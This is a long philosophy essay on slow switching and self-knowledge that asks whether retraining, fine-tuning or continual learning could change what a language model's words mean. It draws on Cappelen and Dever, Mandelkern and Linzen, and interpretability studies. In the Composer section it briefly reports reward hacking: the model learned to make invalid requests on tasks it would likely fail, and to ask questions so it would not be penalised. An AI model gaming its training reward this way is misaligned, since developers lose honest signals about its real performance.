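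There is no agreed standard for how near a possibility must be to threaten knowledge. Mulnix, in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, asks whether façades would matter if they were in another countryside two miles from Henry's, and suggests that a person's circumstances may not determine a single set of relevant alternatives. Some cases are clear, though. Bartholain (2023), in *Externalist Internalism*, uses Jessica Brown's example of birdwatchers. A beginner who can't tell crows from rooks does not know that she is looking at a crow if there are plenty of rooks about. An expert can know it even though she would mistake a certain rare bird for a crow, provided that the rare bird lives in a remote area she is unlikely to visit.

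Ruth's sister, who never left Leeds, is like the expert. Suppose half of her school friends emigrated to the United States and now mean the American tree by "sycamore", so that switching is common among people like her. Her own concept would have switched by now only if she had left years ago and stayed away, whereas Henry would have made his mistake if he had just looked at a different building. Because switching is slow, the possibility of having switched is remote for most people who stay at home, however many of their friends have moved. It is less remote for someone who nearly took a job in Philadelphia ten years ago, and it is hard to say whether nearly moving that long ago should affect what she knows about her thoughts today.

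Other people always have a twin concept available. Bartholain imagines Olivia, who grows up speaking English and French and spends her summers in England and her winters in France. She believes that "prune" means the same in both languages, but a French *prune* is a plum. Since she defers to English speakers in England and French speakers in France, she has two concepts that she takes to be one. When she thinks that she loves prune tarts, she could easily have been thinking in French, and so about plums. If knowing what one is thinking requires ruling out such possibilities, Olivia doesn't know what she is thinking, even if hardly anyone else is in her position.

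So Ludlow would do better to look for people like Olivia than for a high average rate of switching. His example of the philosophy student is promising because she only has to talk to a different set of colleagues. The average matters more if the same mechanism affects everyone, as it would if people constantly moved between groups at home and stayed in each long enough to adopt its meanings.

### A limit on how common switches can be

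Brown argued in 2004 that switches between linguistic communities could never become the norm, because they require two communities that use a word differently and a traveller who hasn't noticed. If people moved back and forth all the time, the communities would tend to settle on one meaning, or travellers would learn about the difference. Mulnix reports a related point by Sawyer about natural kinds. If lookalike substances were everywhere, perhaps people would use "water" for anything that looked and tasted right, rather than for one particular kind of liquid, and so would have no twin concepts to confuse.

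Bartholain accepts Brown's argument but denies that it makes switches irrelevant. Something can happen often without being the norm, as changes of government do in Britain. The pound coins support her, since the great majority were genuine even in the bad years. Brown's argument does rule out a world in which nearly everyone's words keep switching, so Ludlow can't strengthen his case indefinitely by adding more travellers.

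Bartholain estimates that unnoticed switches in words like "chicory" may happen "on a handful of occasions during a lifetime", and thinks that switches in thoughts about natural kinds are rarer still. She argues that unnoticed changes in thought are nonetheless sometimes relevant to us, and uses other kinds of change to show this. A diner at a sushi conveyor belt thinks that a roll looks good, loses sight of it, and has what seems to be the same thought about another roll. A man knows that his rubbish bin is on the pavement until a neighbour wheels it in, after which he only believes it. If knowing is a state of mind, as some externalists hold, his state of mind has changed without his noticing.

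Unnoticed changes of this last kind must be very frequent. But they aren't evidence that slow switching is common, because they happen in an instant and don't change anyone's concepts. The diner means the same thing by "roll" throughout. Her example may show that externalists have to explain more about self-knowledge than cases involving words like "chicory", but we can't learn much about how often ordinary speakers acquire twin concepts from a total that includes rolls and bins.

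### The exchange of 1997

Warfield replied in 1997 that externalism and armchair self-knowledge would be compatible even if switches were regular. His reply depends on what could be true in other possible worlds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. In a world where people stayed put and everyone used words in the same way, externalism could be true and people could still know their own thoughts from the armchair. Ludlow answered that it would be a serious enough problem if externalists could not have such knowledge in our world.

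Warfield is right that no one can prove externalism rules out armchair self-knowledge by appealing to facts about British and American greengrocers, because those facts might have been different. But most people who worry about the conflict want to know whether they themselves can know what they are thinking. Learning that people can in a world where switching is rarer would do little to reassure them.

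Ludlow's answer also gives a person who is sure of her self-knowledge a new argument against externalism. She could reason that if externalism were true, she would often not know what she was thinking, because of how people move and talk. Since she does know, externalism is false. One of her premises would rest on evidence from linguists and migration statistics, which is unusual for an argument about the nature of thought. Externalists could dispute the statistics or deny that common switching threatens self-knowledge.

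Warfield's position also has the awkward consequence that nobody can tell from the armchair whether she has armchair self-knowledge, since having it depends on switches being rare. Ruth might know what she is thinking, but she would have to investigate how other people use their words to find out that she knows it. Many philosophers would accept this, since they deny that a person who knows something must also know that she knows it. But it differs greatly from the traditional view that a person's mind is open to her.

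### When the judgement changes with the thought

Falvey and Owens denied that common switches would threaten self-knowledge, because a person's judgement about what she is thinking changes along with the thought. The shopkeeper would still believe a coin was genuine if it were fake, but if Biff had been thinking about the other plant, his judgement about what he was thinking would have changed too.

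The coin analogy has a serious weakness. If 2.5% of pound coins are fake, someone who takes every pound coin she handles to be genuine will be wrong about 2.5% of the time. About 4% of Biff's eight-word thoughts contain a switched word, but his judgements about what he is thinking at the moment are true even in those cases, so the 4% is not an error rate.

Bartholain shows that the disagreement depends on which condition knowledge has to meet. Many philosophers now accept a safety condition, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. For birdwatchers, requiring safety gives the same result as requiring the ability to discriminate, because someone who can't tell a crow from a rook could easily have called a rook a crow. For self-knowledge, the two requirements give different results, because Biff's present judgement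 is safe even though he can't tell the thought he is having from its twin. If safety is enough for knowledge, no rate of switching is too high for this kind of judgement.

Bartholain doubts that this is much comfort to externalists, because such judgements make up so little of what people know about their own minds. Memories are a more important example. Suppose Ludlow's later view of memory is right and Biff has lost his old concepts. When he recalls a thought he had in Ohio, his belief about what he thought will be false if that thought contained a switched word. For eight-word thoughts, the 4% really would be an error rate, and the comparison with coins would work much better. If memory preserves the old contents, as Burge holds, these errors don't occur.

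### Should self-knowledge depend on luck?

In 2006, Sanford Goldberg raised a different objection to externalists who, like Warfield, admit that relevant switches would destroy armchair self-knowledge. Descartes thought he could know what he was thinking even if an evil demon were deceiving him about the whole external world, and many people agree. Goldberg worries that these externalists have given up this conviction, even if switches turn out to be extremely rare. On their view, Ruth's sister would know her own thoughts only because she was lucky enough to live where words keep their meanings, much as Henry knows about barns only because nobody has put up façades.

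The worry doesn't depend on how often switching happens, so better evidence about emigrants would not remove it. People accept that luck of this kind affects what they know about the world. *Deference and Self-Knowledge* points out that a man knows his parents when he sees them, even though he could not tell if someone replaced them with perfect duplicates. Goldberg notes that knowledge of one's own present thoughts was supposed to be more secure than that.

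Parent (2015), in *Externalism and "knowing what" one thinks*, offers externalists a way to keep some of this security. He argues that whether someone knows what she is thinking depends on our purpose in asking. If the purpose is to tell water from twin water, Oscar does not know what he is thinking. But if a sceptic challenges him to produce one thing he is certain of, he can offer his judgement that he is thinking that water is wet, which has to be true on either planet. Parent holds that, for that purpose, Oscar does know what he is thinking, and would know it even if switches were a relevant alternative.

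This answers the sceptic's challenge, although Oscar could have met it with almost any thought. People usually want to know what they think for other purposes, such as telling someone else or checking whether they have changed their minds. Checking for a change of mind requires comparing a present thought with an earlier one, and an unnoticed switch could mislead them about how the two compare.

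## What fixes the meaning of a model's words, and what could switch it?

Biff and Ruth can switch without noticing only because what they mean depends partly on the people and plants around them. The same condition applies to a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of human writing to produce text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what text it produces in response to its input. If the words in that text mean nothing, or if their meaning depends only on the weights, no change of surroundings can switch their meaning.

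Slow switching began as a claim about thoughts, and it is controversial whether models have any. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) avoid that dispute by asking only whether a model's words refer to things in the world, which they could do even if the model itself never refers to anything. Philosophers disagree about this narrower question too, and their answers imply quite different things about how easily a model could switch.

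### Words that come with a history

If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that spelled "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the trail wouldn't be about anyone. But if Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence, his message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong, so nothing substantial he believes singles out Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

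A model could get the name in the same way. The strings of symbols it receives already have histories that connect them to apples, whether or not the model has any access to those histories. This is the reply to sceptics who object that a model receives only strings and has never seen or tasted an apple, so nothing connects its word "apple" to apples.

This doesn't prove that a model's words refer, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim it does. They think reference depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community, and the main evidence that it does is that it uses language in ordinary ways. They compare the model to Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns to exchange messages through a screen. Most people would accept Izzy as a fellow speaker, but that may be because he is human and presumably wants to be understood.

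The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that machines could share our concepts by deferring to human usage, much as Putnam relied on other people to tell elms from beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen report that he accepts this for chatbots but not for language models. If he is right, a company that turns a language model into a chatbot may give the model's words content they lacked before.

On either view, a model could switch if it started inheriting its words from different people. If a company took a model that learned from American cookery sites and trained it further on British ones, the model's word "chicory" might come to apply to the plant that Britons call chicory, as Biff's did. Neither view specifies how much British text this would take.

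But most large models learn from British and American text together, so they have no single home community to leave. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many communities at once and that what its words refer to may then be largely indeterminate, as they say is true of people on a smaller scale. A general model's "chicory" may therefore start out in the state Jackman thinks Biff's word reaches after many flights. Further training on British text might give the word its first definite reference rather than replace an existing one.

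### Training and what users want to know

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) offers a third account. Its main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which a bank uses to assess loan applications. The program learned from old cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk". After each attempt, a scoring rule measured how far its output was from the label, and training adjusted the weights to improve the score. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the program's outputs are about high risk because training matched them to labels for high risk.

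The details of training leave more than one candidate for what the outputs are about. Suppose SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, caps the penalty, so it penalizes a very confident mistake almost as much as an even more confident one. If the program gives a high-risk borrower a 1% chance of being high risk, the penalty is 1.96, and lowering that chance to 0.1% raises the penalty by less than 2%. Under log loss, another common rule, the same change raises the penalty from 2 to 3. If a theory judges fit by the Brier score, the outputs might therefore be about high risk, but if it uses log loss, they might be about the odder property of being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk borrower of some other kind.

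Cappelen and Dever choose between such theories by asking which one would give the program's users the most knowledge. The answer can depend on the bank's policies. If the bank never lends to bitcoin speculators, its staff need the program only for other applicants, and "high risk" is the more useful reading. If the bank does lend to them, the odder reading has the advantage of making the program's outputs about speculators true.

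This implies that content can change very easily. A bank might change what SmartCredit's outputs mean by dropping its ban on speculators, without anyone altering the program. This is easier to accept if one compares the program to a gauge than if one thinks of meaning as something the program has. What a gauge's needle indicates depends partly on what people have connected the gauge to and what they use it for.

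### From the United States to California

Cappelen and Dever also describe a system that assesses the health of an economy. At first its data come from the whole United States, and when it outputs "The economic outlook is good", that sentence is about the American economy. Over time the system relies more and more on the data from California, perhaps because they are the most predictive. It still receives the other data, and its outputs have the same form as before. This raises the question of whether they are still about the American economy or are now about California's.

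As long as California and the country rise and fall together, users have no reason to ask which one the system's sentences are about. The question matters if California booms while most other states are in recession, and the system produces "Economy is doing great". If the sentence is about the United States, it is false and the system has become less reliable, but if it is about California, it is true and users who take it to be about the country have misunderstood it.

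Under Evans's theory, an interpreter would ask whether California had become the dominant source of the system's information. Cappelen and Dever adopt a version of that theory, but think that what counts as dominant depends on what interpreters care about. If the system is very accurate about California and fairly accurate about the whole country, users have to choose between precise knowledge of one state and rougher knowledge of all fifty. The example has no single right answer until someone specifies what the users want the information for.

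But users may want different things. A state treasurer in Sacramento and a federal budget official in Washington could read the same sentence on the same morning. The sentence might be about California for the treasurer and the United States for the official, but then the system's content didn't drift at all in the official's case. Or the interests of most users might determine what the sentence is about, in which case the content could change because more Californians bought subscriptions.

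Of all Cappelen and Dever's examples, this one most resembles slow switching. The change is gradual, the words stay the same, and users could easily miss it. Unlike in Biff's case, the system never loses contact with what it was originally about, because California is part of the United States.

### A loan model that seems to get worse

In another of their examples, a programmer trains a system to predict which borrowers will default, using thousands of old loans and feedback on whether each borrower repaid. The system becomes very good at this but still makes some mistakes. The programmer then realises that some mistakes cost far more than others, and retrains the system with feedback on how much money each verdict would have lost the bank.

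Suppose the bank tests both versions on a hundred old loans, of which twenty ended in default. Fifteen of the defaults were on small loans and cost the bank $500 each, and five were on large loans and cost it $50,000 each. The original version flags thirteen of the small defaults and three of the large ones. The retrained version flags all five large defaults and none of the small ones. Neither flags a loan that the borrower repaid.

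The original version misses four defaults, costing $101,000, while the retrained version misses fifteen, costing only $7,500. If a flag still means "this borrower will default", the system's accuracy has fallen from 96% to 85%. But Cappelen and Dever suggest the new training has turned a default detector into a costly-default detector. If a flag now means "this borrower will default at great cost", the retrained version made no mistakes in the test.

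Someone could reply that the system is just a worse default detector that makes more money. The test results fit both descriptions, much as a record of how Nadia sorted her cups could not show whether she had changed a belief or a concept. If training fixes content, the retraining is a good reason to prefer Cappelen and Dever's description, since the feedback no longer rewarded the system for detecting every default. The programmer who chose the new feedback knows about the change, but a loan officer who sees only the flags might not, and could tell a customer with a small loan that the system predicts she will repay it.

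The new meaning becomes less certain when the programmer next retrains the system on the bank's overall financial health, and profits rise sharply. Cappelen and Dever object to the idea that a favourable verdict now means "this loan will improve the bank's finances". They imagine a human adviser who gives that answer when asked what he looks for in an application. He would be telling the bank why he uses his rule, when it wanted to know what the rule was.

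The objection seems right, but it also counts against their account of the previous version. "Costly default" describes what the feedback penalised, and the system might have avoided the penalties by detecting something else, such as large loans to people with seasonal jobs. Cappelen and Dever allow for this by saying only that the new patterns match "something like costly default". The retrained system probably no longer detects defaults as such, but it is less clear exactly what it detects instead.

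### If the outputs mean nothing

All these accounts assume that a model's outputs are about something, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. If a woman says "There is something in the boot", she may be talking about footwear or, in British English, about the back of a car. Her intention settles which variety of English she is speaking, but on their view nothing settles this when a model produces the sentence.

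Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism for human speakers but think that even deferring to other speakers requires an intention. They cite Kripke, who pointed out that a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. To inherit the name's reference, he must intend to use it as the people he learned it from do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention may be very slight, as it is in young children, and leave open whether models could have such an intention.

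Some of the case against models rests on how they process text. A model first breaks text into short pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) note in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that models of the current type then adjust these numbers to suit the context, as BERT did with words on Reddit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model cannot distinguish the millions of men named "Muhammad" because the name gets the same list whichever man it stands for, but the lists are the same only before this adjustment. The adjustment doesn't show that models have intentions, but it removes one reason for thinking that they can't keep two meanings of a word apart.

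Hattiangadi and Schoubye also offer a Twin Earth story for models. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in its texts were the same as in ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. They use the example against the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, who hold that models' outputs get meaning from human texts somewhat as photocopies do. An externalist could accept every detail of the story but conclude instead, as Putnam did about Oscar and his twin, that the two models' words mean different things even though the models are alike inside.

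If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, no language model has ever switched, however often it is retrained, and only its readers' interpretations can change. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning readers supply "ersatz" meaning, and they recommend the interpretation likely to teach the reader most. Cappelen and Dever use nearly the same principle to determine what outputs really mean. So the two sides could give users of a drifting system the same practical advice while disagreeing about whether its content had changed.

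Arai and Tsugawa think that models' outputs have meaning, but that this meaning does not come from a relation to things in the world. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom the meaning of a sentence depends on the inferences that speakers treat as correct. To understand "This is an elm", for example, one must be prepared to infer that it is a tree. They think that training on human ratings gives models a share in these norms of inference, but they say more evidence is needed before models can count against externalism.

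On this view, Oscar's move would presumably not change what his words mean if the difference between H2O and XYZ didn't affect anyone's reasoning. Retraining could still change what a model's words mean if human raters began to reward different inferences. Biff's case is less clear. He draws the same inferences about chicory in Ohio and London, but greengrocers in the two places draw different ones, and a theory based on shared norms may have to take account of theirs.

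### Changed weights and changed content

A list of every update to a model would show how often its weights changed, but not how often its content did. If externalism applies to models, either can change without the other:

| | Content stays the same | Content changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights stay the same** | Someone copies a duck recogniser from a computer in Oslo to one in Austin | A bank changes its lending policy, if users' interests help to fix content |
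| **Weights change** | A cancer detector learns to correct its trainers' mistakes | A programmer retrains a default detector on the cost of its errors |

Cappelen and Dever raise the first and third of these examples as open questions, though the answers in the table are the natural ones. The copied recogniser is the product of the same training, so its outputs should still be about ducks. The cancer detector keeps adjusting after its initial training, and its outputs come to differ from some of the original labels. If doctors find that those labels were wrong, the detector has become better at detecting cancer, and we don't need to say that its outputs are about anything else.

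The detector might also come to track a category that makes better medical sense than "cancer", and doctors might then recognise that "cancer" had grouped together different conditions. Or it might end up tracking some unimportant mixture of features in the blood. In either case, one could say that the content of its outputs has changed, or that they are still about cancer but are now often wrong. Cappelen and Dever compare the detector to a human researcher whose work goes through the same changes while he keeps using the word "cancer". They suspect that some of these questions have no answer until people develop settled habits of interpreting such systems.

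Moving a model can also change what its outputs are about without switching the meaning of its words. Cappelen and Dever describe a safety program whose output "safe" means that it is safe to go outdoors where the user is. If its owner takes it from Oslo to Stockholm, the output is then about Stockholm. The output works like the word "here", and nobody thinks that travellers acquire a new concept of "here" at each stop.

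### A frozen model in a federal agency

The most puzzling combination is new content with old weights, and a recent change in official language provides an example. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines the new term by reference to the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.

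"Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The order gives agencies that had always said "AI" a new name for the same technology, much as Americans in Australia learn to say "capsicum". For anyone who already used "superintelligence" in the older sense, it applies a familiar word to a much broader class of things. This is close to Burge's arthritis example, in which a second community also uses the word for other ailments.

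Suppose an agency installed a language model in the summer of 2026 and has not changed its weights since. In December an official asks it whether her office uses any super intelligence, and it replies, "No, superintelligence does not yet exist." The reply is true in the older sense of the word but false in the order's sense, because the model itself is a counterexample. Real chatbots have given similar answers. When Thorne (2026), in *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, asked ChatGPT and Gemini which term they preferred, one reply described superintelligence as a hypothetical level of capability and "not simply another name for AI".

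If a word's history fixes its reference, the model's word still has the older sense, because the texts the model learned from used it that way and no order can change those texts. But Mandelkern and Linzen also give the speech community a role, and they include models in one mainly because models interact with people in ordinary ways. The people this model now interacts with are federal officials, so Mandelkern and Linzen's account doesn't clearly favour either answer.

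Cappelen and Dever's emphasis on users probably still favours the old sense, at least for replies like this, because that interpretation gives the officials the most knowledge. The officials now have an official use for the term, but almost everything the model produces about superintelligence comes from texts about a hypothetical intellect. If they took those outputs to be about ordinary software, they would acquire many false beliefs. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the reply has no meaning of its own, and the order can affect only how the official reads it.

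It is also doubtful that the order has created a community with a settled new meaning. Giella found both terms on the websites of several agencies, and half of the twelve projects in one Department of Energy announcement had "AI" in their descriptions. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and job titles but kept the old wording in legal language and historical records. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". The federal definition may change too, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal one, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

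Most officials therefore know both senses and can tell them apart, just as people know that "school" can mean a building or an institution. An unnoticed change would be more likely years later, among recruits who had only ever met the official sense, like the younger townspeople who knew only the hermit as Turnip. Ruth gathers more information about American trees every year she stays in Philadelphia, but the model would accumulate none if its weights stayed fixed and it kept no record of its conversations. By the test of where its information comes from, more time in the agency would then bring it no closer to a switch.

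If the agency instead added the order's definition to the instructions that accompany every question, the model would probably use "Super Intelligence" for ordinary software without any change to its weights, and would return to the older use as soon as someone deleted the instructions. This is more like Ruth's conversation with the park ranger than Oscar's switch. Ruth might mean the American tree by "sycamore" in that conversation, but only until she phoned her sister that evening.

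## How often are deployed models changed, and do their concepts change too?

Like the agency's frozen model, most language models keep the same weights from release until the developer withdraws them. But a few developers keep training a model while people use it, many fine-tune a general model for one field before releasing it, and the largest replace their models every few months. These practices differ a good deal in how often they happen and how likely they are to change what a word means.

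### Models that stay the same between releases

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, so a user's corrections in a chat don't change them. This is partly a precaution. If every conversation trained the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget much of its original training.

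In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises customers that each identifier for a Claude model, such as "claude-sonnet-4-6", refers to one fixed set of weights, and that any updated model gets a new identifier. Some older models also have a shorter alias that points to their latest dated version, so a programmer who relied on an alias could end up using different weights without changing her own software. Anthropic also adjusts the software around its models, such as safety filters, which can slightly alter how a model behaves even though its weights are the same.

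Deployed systems also adapt without changes to their weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that save useful memories and revise their own instructions, often with a person approving the changes. It describes routine weight updates as harder, because a company would first need to know how to prevent forgetting, keep out malicious data and undo a bad update. A saved note can affect how a model uses a word, as can the instructions that the agency might add to its frozen model.

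### A new version of Composer every five hours

Composer, a model that writes and edits code, is an exception. Cursor, the code-editor company that owns it, described in March 2026 how it trains the model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes each round as follows.

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from people's interactions with the current checkpoint.
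2. Its software turns the users' responses into reward signals, which are scores for what the model did.
3. Training adjusts all the model's weights to make well-scored behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests and releases it if it is not significantly worse than the last one.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor could release more than thirty versions a week if it never paused. But "as often as every five hours" is its fastest pace, not its average. When the company tested the method on users of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

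These changes in behaviour don't require any word to change its meaning, and neither do two others that arose from loopholes in the training. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to another program, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. If it asked a user which file she meant, "file" still applied to the same things as before, even though the reward had made such questions more frequent for a bad reason. A theory on which training fixes content has to allow for this, or it would imply that the question was about avoiding a penalty.

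Feedback from users could still affect meaning. Suppose Composer responds to "clean up this function" by renaming variables, and users keep undoing its work because they wanted it to remove duplicated code. Some weeks later, it removes the duplicated code. It is natural to say that the model has become better at doing what programmers had always meant by "clean up". It is like Burge's patient after his talk with the doctor, since the people correcting it use the phrase as other programmers do.

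A switch would require users who mean something different by their words than the people whose writing the model first learned from. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which might provide such users. One firm may use "account" to mean a company that buys its products, while most others use it to mean a person's login. After months of feedback from that firm alone, Composer might adopt the firm's sense by default, and nobody there would notice because they all use the word that way. But the firm's code usually shows which sense is meant, and Composer reads the code before editing it, so it could get the word right without any change to its weights.

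Systems that update their weights in use were still uncommon in late 2026. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) describes one commercial example, a feature from MVTec that lets image-recognition software adapt to changes in a production environment. If a factory begins making a different part, the software's label "faulty" may come to apply to different flaws, much as the retrained loan model's flags came to mark costly defaults. The engineers who changed the part would know about the change, though. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a service for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, that would keep training them on their own experience.

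In November 2026 a team led by Jiajun Fan had a model edit its own weights. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thought the team's paper might prove to be a major turning point. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, the model examined its failures on mathematics problems and found an internal pattern that distinguished the answers it had finished from those that ran out of space. It weakened that pattern, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. This was an experiment, not a product, and the edit apparently made the model more likely to finish its answers. Nothing about it suggests that the model's concepts, such as "triangle" or "prime", changed.

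### Learning and forgetting made-up concepts

Composer's updates reward behaviour. Continual pre-training seems more likely to affect concepts, because it trains a model to predict the next word in a large body of new text, which is how the model first learned its vocabulary. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (January 2026) tested how well models acquire and keep concepts under such training.

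The researchers chose 1,000 concepts, half of them concrete, like "dog", and half abstract, like "love". They took everyday facts about each concept from a public database, such as that dogs can run, and replaced the concept's name with an invented one so that no model could have already learned it. They trained four models, with between 0.7 and 8 billion weights, on sentences stating these facts, and then on biographies unrelated to the concepts. After each stage, they gave the models the beginnings of new sentences about 500 of the concepts and measured how strongly each model favoured the right ending.

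The models learned some concepts much better than others, and the concepts a model had learned most strongly also tended to weaken most during the second stage. Similar concepts interfered with each other. The smallest model gave the right ending an average probability of 57.5% when it learned a concept together with the hundred most similar ones, compared with 75.9% when it learned a concept with the hundred least similar. The other three models showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

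In a separate test, Yao and colleagues taught the smallest model recent facts about the real world and then trained it on the biographies. Its accuracy on the real-world facts was then 1.93%. The model kept much more when the researchers mixed some of the old material into the new training, a technique called replay. Accuracy was 60.94% at a replay ratio of 10% with randomly chosen material, and 69.15% with the material their analysis marked as most at risk.

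An externalist need not describe a fall to 2% as the loss of many concepts. If a word's history fixes its reference, as in Luke's message about Peano, a model could forget every fact about dogs and still produce a word that refers to them. The loss matters more on Evans's theory, because a word with little old information attached can easily acquire a new dominant source. Replay works against this by keeping the old source in the training mixture, where the old material plays much the same part as Heal's remembered samples.

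The experiment could not have produced a slow switch, because it used only new words, which had no earlier meaning to lose. To look for one, researchers would have to take a word that a model already used, train the model on text from people who apply the word to something else, and see what happened to the old use. The interference between similar concepts suggests that the old and new uses might compete, because few concepts are as similar as a concept and its twin.

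Developers have practical reasons to prevent this sort of damage, whatever they think about reference. The method in *Learning, Fast and Slow* puts task-specific information in the model's instructions where possible, so the weights need to change less. The resulting models forgot less than models trained only by changing their weights, and their outputs stayed up to 70% closer to the original model's by a standard measure.

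### "Consideration" and "positive"

Domain fine-tuning looks more like travel between linguistic communities, and *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) describes it in nearly those terms. On its account, a general model predicts words in a broad variety of a language such as English, and fine-tuning makes the model more accurate in a narrower one, such as the English of customer-service transcripts. Ludlow's lawyers and cooks, who use ordinary words in their own ways, are communities of this sort.

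Some words clearly have a separate sense in a particular field. In contract law, "consideration" is what each side gives or promises in return for what the other side gives. In a clinic, a "positive" result means that the test found what it was looking for, which is often bad news. A general model has been trained on many examples of both senses of each word and can usually tell from the context which one applies. If a company trains it on contracts, it will probably default to the legal sense of "consideration" when there is little context, but it already knew both senses, like someone who knows both meanings of "python" and then takes up programming.

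A word like "chronic" might be a better candidate for a switch. Doctors use it for long-lasting conditions, while some patients use it for severe pain. Both meanings fit "She has chronic back pain", so context often wouldn't show which one was intended. A general model may have learned a mixture of the two, and medical training would push it towards the doctors' use.

But Burge would not call that a switch. Patients who misuse "chronic" would accept a doctor's correction, so on his view the word meant "long-lasting" even when they said it, and the model has only corrected a mistake. The everyday sense of "consideration" is different, because people who praise someone's consideration for others would not defer to a contract lawyer about what the word means. This is a reason to doubt that domain fine-tuning produces many slow switches. People often defer to professionals when the everyday and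 professional uses are close enough to confuse, and the two senses are often easy to tell apart when people don't defer.

Specialised models also seem to go through this change only once or a few times. Aloe, a family of medical models, has an Alpha version built from Meta's Llama 3 and a Beta version built from Qwen2.5, a general model from a different company. Because the Beta model started from different weights, it did not gradually move away from what the Alpha model had learned.

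### Comparing the insides of a model before and after

Researchers can look for changes in concepts more directly by comparing a model's internal workings before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues did this for eight models, including the two Aloe models and a third medical one. They ran medical articles through each model and recorded which of its artificial neurons were active. The medical models used largely the same neurons as the general models they came from and had very similar weights. Tanwar and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had changed only a small part of how the models represent text.

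But a small change in the weights can have a large effect. When the researchers removed the shifts that fine-tuning had produced in Aloe Alpha, its average accuracy on ten medical tests fell from 72% to 25%. For the medical model built on Microsoft's Phi-3.5, it fell only from 79.3% to 78.9%. Much of Aloe's fall is probably due to a loss of skill at following instructions, because it was built on a raw model that had never had such training, whereas the Phi model was built on one that had. Either way, we can learn little about any one word from the overall similarity of two models, just as Biff's vocabulary would look almost unchanged after his years in London even if one word had changed its meaning.

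A tool called a crosscoder can compare a model before and after fine-tuning in more detail. It breaks down the numbers that represent text inside both models into one shared set of features, which are patterns that often correspond to something recognisable, such as a request for dangerous instructions. It also estimates how much each feature contributes to each model. A feature that contributes only to the fine-tuned model looks like a new concept.

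In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many features that seemed new after further training were already in the original model. They compared a small Google model, Gemma 2, with a version that had further training on medical text. An older type of crosscoder marked 246 features as belonging only to the medical model, but 235 of these were also in the original. An improved type marked none, although a separate measure still picked out 13 of its features as largely specific to the medical model. When they compared the raw version of Gemma 2 with the version Google trained for conversation, the improved crosscoder marked 134 features, only one of them wrongly. Training for conversation therefore seems to have added more new features than training on medicine did.

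This is some evidence that medical fine-tuning leaves most concepts alone, but crosscoders can err in both directions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle effects of narrow fine-tuning, so a result of zero could mean that the tool missed a change. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) points out that many features that crosscoders mark as specific to one model are concepts that both models share.

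Minder and colleagues mention a limitation that matters more for slow switching, which is that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different text. When they compared the raw and conversational models, the older crosscoder produced 109 pairs of features, one from each model, that were almost identical as patterns. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly in different contexts. Minder and colleagues suggest that the models represented some concepts in the same way but used them on different occasions. An internalist might count this as a change of concept, while an externalist could call it a change of habit, as in Nadia's case with the tall cups.

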